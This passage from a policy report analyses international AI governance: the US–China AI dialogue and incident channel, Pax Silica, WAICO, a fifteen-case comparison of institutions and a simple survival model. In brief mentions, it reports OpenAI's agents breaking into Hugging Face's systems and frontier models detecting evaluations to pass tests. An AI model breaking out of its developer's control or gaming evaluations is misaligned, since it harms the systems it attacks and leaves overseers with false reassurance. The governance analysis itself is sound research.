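Trump and Xi approved the idea at a summit in Washington later that week. They agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the name does not mean that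 the two governments agreed to discuss machines smarter than humans.

China's one-page statement gave few details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On the day the governments announced the results, Trump said that the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

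Chinese negotiators hoped to settle some of this in November. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, lists defining a "major risk" as the first task. The two sides would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if either failed to report one.

The definition affects which incidents one country would have to report to the other. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, a rule that covered any escape from a developer's control would have required the United States to tell China, while a rule limited to attacks on the other country's systems might not have.

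### What the November meetings produced

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the incident channel was still not working. Until then, the governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

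Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The White House put that understanding in writing, but the new agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

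Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. A day earlier, he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he accepts limits agreed with China alone, but they leave little room for an international body.

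The two governments planned the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place. The leaders made two promises at the November meetings, but there was still no working channel when they met.

An older arrangement suggests what could interrupt the channel. Since 1998 the American and Chinese militaries have met under a maritime agreement to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. Its working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The meetings have outlasted five changes of party in the White House, but China suspended them in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024.

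Disputes between the two countries may therefore threaten an AI channel more than American elections do. One military agreement is weak evidence, but the danger is serious because a warning would matter most during a dispute. If an AI system damaged a Chinese power grid during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the United States had intended it. The governments could make the channel less fragile by assigning permanent staff to answer it and testing it every month, so that it would not depend on Bessent and He.

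### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 to reduce its partners' dependence on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration with the United States. VOA's list leaves out Britain. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign at the time.

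According to an editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration that has grown to 26 signatories. Signing requires little of a government, so the number of signatories is a weak sign of commitment.

Ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. The signatories also agreed to create working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

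- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The declaration is mainly about supply chains and security. Its signatories want to stop others from stealing or smuggling AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the industry needs. They did not promise to test models for dangerous capabilities or to share the results with one another. The last working group could take up such work, but governments can protect a model from theft without knowing whether it is dangerous.

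Pax Silica could still become useful for oversight. Its members include Japan, which supplies essential chipmaking equipment, and South Korea, which dominates advanced memory. Governments that learn to trace chips to catch smugglers could use the same skills to check compliance with limits on large training runs, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require. But that treaty would need China's cooperation, and Pax Silica exists largely to reduce dependence on China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said that China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

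### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. That November, Xi said it could set rules for AI and make the technology a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The Standard reported that WAICO had 37 members by November, including Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam.

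According to the official account in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the document a treaty, which is probably right, since governments normally create such organizations by treaty. It is unclear whether the agreement has taken effect or how many ratifications it needs. Official announcements already call the signatories founding members, but the agreement may not bind them until they ratify it.

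WAICO's secretariat and funding are equally uncertain. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI institutions and agreements a month before the signing. They scored each out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one, and the Council of Europe's AI convention scored four. The signing probably raised WAICO's score by fixing its charter and first members, but the official announcements mention no budget, staff or voting rules. A host country often pays much of a new organization's early costs, so China may do so for WAICO.

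Guey and colleagues also measured what each institution emphasizes. They scored seven principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, and the network of AI safety institutes scored −1. The three positive terms add up to at most 3, so rights and safety together can have contributed no more than one point to WAICO's score. The index suggests that WAICO will give priority to helping poorer countries use AI, but it doesn't reliably show how seriously China takes frontier risks, because it combines human rights and safety in one term. A government could care little about human rights but a lot about losing control of a powerful model. WAICO's score is also based on its early statements of purpose, since it had no record to judge.

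The founding agreement sets the goal of AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, which would allow work on frontier models but does not require it. That work could be valuable because China is outside both the network of institutes and the Paris call. Chinese companies might accept testing standards from an organization that their government leads, but they could also use those standards as a reason to ignore stricter ones from elsewhere.

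### Different exposure to elections

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Informal coalition | Probably a treaty body, still being set up |
| Reported members | 26 | 37 |
| Main subject | Supply chains and security | Access to AI, development and governance |
| Sponsor | United States | China |
| When the sponsor's leader could change | January 2029 at the latest | Possibly at the party congress due in 2027 |

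Of the two, Pax Silica is more vulnerable to an election. The United States will have a new president by January 2029, perhaps another Republican, and that president could abandon the group as easily as Trump left Biden's Partnership for Atlantic Cooperation.

But Pax Silica's purpose has support in both American parties. Biden introduced broad controls on chip exports to China in 2022, and Trump has kept many of them, although he allows some sales. A Democratic president might therefore continue Pax Silica, as Obama continued Bush's Proliferation Security Initiative, or replace it with a similar group under another name. If the United States left, the other members could still coordinate their mineral supplies, but they would have much less influence over American chip designers.

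China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, so WAICO is less likely to lose its sponsor's support in any given year. When a change does come, it could be more abrupt, because studies often find that leadership changes shift policy most in autocracies. WAICO's treaty would give the other members a legal basis for continuing if China lost interest, but it would not guarantee money and staff, a problem UNASUR's members also faced.

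Several countries are trying to avoid depending on either sponsor. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, according to The Standard. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, whose promises to keep sensitive technology from rivals would be harder to reconcile with membership in a Chinese-led organization. Australia and Singapore signed it, but within days Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore discussed practical cooperation with China. Countries with ties to both sides lose less if one group fails. They could also pass on technical advice that the two sponsors would not accept from each other, although each may withhold its most sensitive information from them.

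Some evidence about durability will arrive before either sponsor changes its leader. Participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed what Pax Silica's working groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). If the working groups have produced nothing by mid-2027, Pax Silica may be losing momentum for reasons unrelated to elections. A meeting that another government organizes and pays for would be a good sign. After January 2029, whether the new US administration sends officials who can make decisions will matter more than whether it keeps the Pax Silica name.

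Early signs of WAICO's durability will be ratifications and contributions from countries other than China. If an election changes a member's government and the new one keeps contributing, that will show more commitment than signing alone. Showing that WAICO oversees frontier AI would take more specific evidence, such as a published test of a leading Chinese model or a warning that led a developer to delay a release.

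## What the cases share, and what they predict for frontier AI oversight

The table below compares fifteen arrangements. The first ten have existed long enough to show how they respond to trouble, while the last five are very new or have not taken effect.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Sponsors | Own staff and budget | Routine work | Change of government in a sponsor | Exists | Active | Does its founding work |
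|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Informal | 1 | No | Exercises | Four, none hostile | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Informal | 1 | No | No | None before the end | Ended 2016 | No | Partly completed |
| Limits in the Iran deal | Informal | 1 | No | No | Hostile | Ended 2025 | No | Not since 2019 |
| Nuclear inspections in Iran | Treaty | Several | Yes | Inspections | Hostile to the deal, not to inspections | Yes | At one site | Mostly not |
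| UNASUR | Treaty | 2 | Yes | Ministers' councils | Several, hostile | Yes | No | No |
| Lima Group | Informal | Several | No | No | Several, hostile | Ended about 2021 | No | No |
| UNESCO | Treaty | 1 | Yes | Education and heritage projects | Several, some hostile | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more conditions from donors |
| AI summits | Informal | One host at a time | No | No | Two, one hostile to the agenda | Yes | Less often | Mostly not |
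| Network of AI institutes | Informal | 2 | No | Joint tests | Two, neither left | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI work at the OECD | Hosted | Several | The host's | Reports and projects | Several, none left | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Hosted | Several | The host's | Reports and meetings | None yet | Yes | Yes | Too early to say |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Several | The host's | None yet | One, did not ratify | Not in force | No | No |
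| US–China incident channel | Informal | 2 | No | None yet | None yet | Agreed | Not by mid-November | No |
| Pax Silica | Informal | 1 | No | Working groups planned | None yet | Yes | Yes | Too early to say |
| WAICO | Probably a treaty | 1 | Unclear | Unclear | None yet | Signed | Unclear | Too early to say |

### What separates the arrangements that lasted

Five of the first ten cases are still active: the Proliferation Security Initiative, UNESCO, the AI summits, the network of institutes and the AI work at the OECD. Legal form poorly predicts which ones are. Predicting that the three with a treaty would last and the other seven would stop is correct for only four of the ten. Predicting that those with staff, including a host's staff, would last and the rest would stop is correct for five, the number expected from random guessing.

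Routine work is a better predictor of whether an arrangement lasts, and it fits seven of the cases. The exceptions are the AI summits, which continue without routine work, and UNASUR and the inspections in Iran, which had plenty of it but did not last.

The factor that best matches which arrangements ended is whether a hostile government took away something the others could not replace. The United States restored the sanctions lifted under the Iran deal, and Iran kept inspectors out of its sites. UNASUR lost most of its budget, and the Lima Group lost several of the members that had let it speak for the region. None of the five active arrangements has suffered such a loss. The Nuclear Security Summits are the only exception, because their participants chose to end them.

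But this explanation relies partly on hindsight. We know UNESCO could replace American money because it did, but a reasonable observer in 2011 might have predicted otherwise. The explanation is more useful when it's easy to tell in advance whether others can replace what is lost. Other governments can sometimes make up for lost money, for example, but they can't grant permission to enter another country's nuclear plants.

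With only ten cases, it is also easy to find a pattern by chance. Suppose we check five features unrelated to survival, and a coin toss decides whether each arrangement has each feature. There is a 61% chance that at least one feature will fit seven or more of the ten cases, as routine work does.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and has a similar difficulty. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tended to have the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the problems. In this report, most of the arrangements that survived a change of government required little of their members, which may be why they survived. But UNASUR and the Lima Group also required little, and they did not last.

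### Choosing what to compare AI with

A forecast of how long AI oversight arrangements will last depends heavily on which past arrangements we compare them with. Informal groups have ended at a rate of about 1% a year, but security bodies have ended more than twice as often as technical ones, and AI oversight involves both security and technical work.

Many researchers compare AI with nuclear technology. Critics cited by Hatz reply that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and depends more on private developers. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being similar. They use nuclear history for its concepts, or as a warning about what will not work.

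This is a good reason to borrow ideas from nuclear arrangements, but it doesn't justify assuming that AI arrangements will end at the same rate. How long nuclear arrangements last is informative about AI arrangements only if the same things would end both.

Frontier AI agreements are probably better compared with past agreements that had a similar task than with those that covered a similar technology. Agreements on testing should be compared with technical standard-setting, and limits on training runs with arms control, where a new government can gain more by leaving. An incident channel is closer to the maritime talks between the American and Chinese militaries, which a dispute over Taiwan interrupted. Analysts could still pick the task that gives the answer they prefer, so they should state which task a forecast covers.

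### Testing the claim about informal oversight

The belief that informal AI oversight will be unstable combines three claims: that informal groups end sooner than treaty bodies, that changes of government cause this, and that AI oversight is mostly informal.

The death rates slightly support the first claim. The real gap could be wider, since Vabulas and Snidal may have missed informal groups that failed early. But the figures for treaty bodies also leave out treaties that never took effect, because these usually create no organization. If the Council of Europe's AI convention never gets the four ratifications it still needs, for example, the statistics will not record a failure. A fair comparison would track each arrangement from the time governments announce that they intend to create it.

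Changes of government clearly do some damage, but the second claim holds only if they damage informal groups more than treaty bodies. The best evidence for this is Iran, where treaty-based inspections far outlasted the deal's limits. UNASUR is the strongest counterexample, since its treaty did not keep members from leaving.

American export controls suggest that political support matters more than legal force. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes how the Biden administration extended these controls in January 2025 to the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). Both the new rule and the existing controls on advanced chips were binding, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the new rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting the chip controls.

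The third claim is too simple, because the OECD and the United Nations run a good deal of the cooperation on AI. Its defenders could answer, largely correctly, that the bodies they host barely touch the most capable models, so the informal arrangements are the ones that matter. The summits took up thresholds for severe risk, and the network develops the tests.

However, the informal part has not failed in the way the claim predicts. The summits and the network continued after the 2024 elections, and the work on thresholds lapsed even though France's president had not changed. Size may also have been a problem. Just before the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the summit too crowded to be likely to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. On this record, informal AI oversight is more likely to continue with little content than to disappear.

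### A simple model of elections and survival

Suppose an arrangement depends on one sponsor. Each term of office in that country brings a hostile government with probability p, and a hostile government ends the arrangement with probability q. The risk in each term is then pq, and the chance of surviving n terms is:

(1 − pq)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the risk is 20% per term, so the chance of surviving three terms (twelve years in the United States) is 0.8³, or 51%.

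Governments could improve these odds by finding a second sponsor that could sustain the arrangement alone. If S is the chance that one sponsor stays throughout, the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − (1 − S)², assuming that a sponsor that leaves does not return. Governments could also place the arrangement inside an existing organization, which might make it harder to end. The table is based on the assumption that hosting halves q to 0.2.

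| Design | After one term | After three terms | After five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sponsor | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| One sponsor, with a host | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| Two sponsors, either sufficient | 96% | 76% | 55% |
| Two sponsors, either sufficient, with a host | 99% | 93% | 83% |
| Two sponsors, both necessary | 64% | 26% | 11% |

A second sponsor helps most in the early years. By the fifth term, one of the two has often left, and a host gives slightly better odds. The bottom row most closely resembles a treaty between the United States and China, although China has no competitive elections and its p is hard to guess.

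The calculation assumes that sponsors' governments change independently of one another. They did not in South America, where five of the seven countries that withdrew from UNASUR announced or completed their exits within two months of each other. If two sponsors always became hostile and left together, the chance of surviving three terms would fall from 76% to 51%, the same as with one sponsor.

The model also treats each term as independent, although some arrangements are much easier to end than others. Suppose hostile governments end half of them with probability 0.8 and never end the other half. The average q is still 0.4, but 61% of the arrangements survive three terms, and about four in five of the survivors are from the half that hostile governments never end. An arrangement that has already outlived a hostile government, as UNESCO has, is therefore more likely to last than the formula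 implies.

These probabilities are invented and pessimistic compared with the historical record. A 20% risk per four-year term is about 5.4% a year, roughly five times the highest estimate of the recorded death rate for informal groups. To match that estimate with p at 0.5, q would have to be about 0.09. A p of 0.5 may also be too high for an arrangement that both parties like. Four of the six US presidential elections since 2003 changed the party in power, and none produced a president hostile to the Proliferation Security Initiative.

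The higher figures are easier to defend if an arrangement counts as ended once it stops doing the work it was founded to do. A hostile government can cause that by withholding test results, and the recorded death rates for arrangements would not show it.

### A few governments and companies

A second sponsor is enough only if it can supply what the first one did. For frontier AI, this may be impossible. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that the rivalry between the United States and China makes binding coordination nearly impossible at present. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

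Even when governments are willing to act, companies make many of the decisions that matter. Chesterman points out that they decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed themselves to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

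Concentration could also make oversight easier, as it did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because an agreement needs fewer participants and there are fewer developers to watch. Companies can also keep a commitment after a change of government. The American developers that signed the Paris call in November 2026 could keep their promises under any president who didn't actively stop them.

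But having few players helps only if they want the same thing. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar basis for an AI agreement until the leading powers agree on what stability would mean. If they are right, concentration would let two governments set up an effective body quickly, but would also let either of them wreck it.

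The United States could also become less important if companies elsewhere catch up. An American exit would then do less damage, but the remaining governments would have more developers to oversee.

### Lasting and adapting

An AI body could become useless even without a change of government, because AI may develop faster than the body's rules. The members of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics dissolved it because computing was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with the bureau. It was one of the few large treaty bodies in Debre and Dijkstra's sample that ceased to exist.

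It might have been worse for an outdated body to survive if other governments had kept relying on it. Rost argues that oversight only works if the overseer can evaluate the system independently. When a company hides a simple system behind trade secrets, forcing it to disclose how the system works can solve the problem. But recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even full access to their weights and training records may not be enough. Rost's ratings are one person's hypotheses, but the danger does not depend on them.

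If governments created an inspectorate in 2028 with a treaty right to run an agreed set of tests, every new model might be able to detect the tests and pass them by 2032. The inspectors would still have their budget and their access, and they would send governments reassuring reports. A government that trusted the reports might be less careful than it would have been with no inspectorate.

It is hard to design a body that both lasts and adapts. A fixed task protects the original purpose but can become obsolete. A looser task lets members respond to events, but also lets them quietly drop the difficult part. Velasco and colleagues think the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded partly because its scope was clearly defined.

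A narrow scope may have a drawback, though. Debre and Dijkstra report that, as they age, bodies with a specific task become more likely to die than general-purpose ones. The result is statistically significant in only one of their models, in which the specialized bodies start with a lower risk of dying but have a higher one after about nine years. The evidence is thin, but it makes sense that a body set up for one task would struggle to survive when that task changes.

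Governments could let AI bodies expire and replace them when the technology changes. Work can continue after an organization ends, and *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) studies such cases among major international organizations. But each replacement requires new negotiations with whichever governments are then in power.

Fixing the purpose and leaving the methods open would often be safer. For instance, a founding agreement could require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before they release it, and technical staff could rewrite the tests every few months. But staff could make the tests too easy under political pressure, so outside experts would need to see enough of the changes to object.

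### Whether institutions need a crisis

These comparisons all assume the future will resemble fairly ordinary years in the past. Chesterman argues that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations, and the Second led to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On this view, today's informal arrangements matter less than what governments build after the first AI disaster.

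Wilkinson and colleagues explain how a crisis could have this effect. It leaves governments less time to decide, weakens those that would normally block an agreement, and makes inaction look worse than cooperation. They cite the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks.

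These examples simplify the history. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. In between, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to research that Hatz reviews, ideas this radical were taken seriously between 1944 and 1951, but the plan failed because of Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics.

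The ozone agreements are a partial exception to the rule that institutions need a crisis. Governments adopted the framework convention two months before scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The discovery probably helped them agree on the stricter Montreal Protocol two years later. Chesterman notes that climate change, where the harm has built up slowly, has not produced comparable action. The rule may also be circular, because almost every institution follows some crisis, and when a crisis produces no institution, one can always say it was not bad enough.

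The events of 2026 are a small test of how governments respond to a scare. The joint statement on mandatory tests, the plan for a US–China incident channel and the Paris call all came in the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident may have contributed to all three, though governments were also responding to rapid progress in AI and to warnings from the heads of AI companies. None of them is binding, so a moderate scare seems to have led to more informal cooperation rather than a treaty.

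A crisis can also destroy institutions. The First World War ended many treaty bodies, and the attacks on Iran stopped most of the inspections there. The outcome depends largely on whether governments think they face the same danger. If AI systems from several countries caused a banking failure, finance ministers would have reason to work together. But if China traced a cyberattack to an American model, it might stop answering the incident channel. The Straits Times reports that Bessent wants the new dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but the dialogue can only do that if both sides keep talking during a dispute.

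Arrangements that begin in a crisis may fade with it, as the Lima Group did. The Financial Stability Board has lasted longer, perhaps because it had continuing work to do and took over from a forum that governments had set up in 1999.

This fits the more cautious part of Wilkinson and colleagues' argument. They acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and find that responses work best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. They recommend writing treaty texts in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks and preparing technical tools such as procedures for shutting down a model. They also want AI institutes to have formal authority to act in an emergency, under preset conditions and democratic control.

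Such preparation would make the present informal arrangements more useful than their modest results suggest. The network of institutes has no emergency role in its mission statement, but its members could agree now on whom to call, what information to share in the first hours and which tests to run. They could rehearse this every year, as members of the Proliferation Security Initiative rehearse intercepting smuggled weapons, so that officials who joined after an election would know their part before an emergency.
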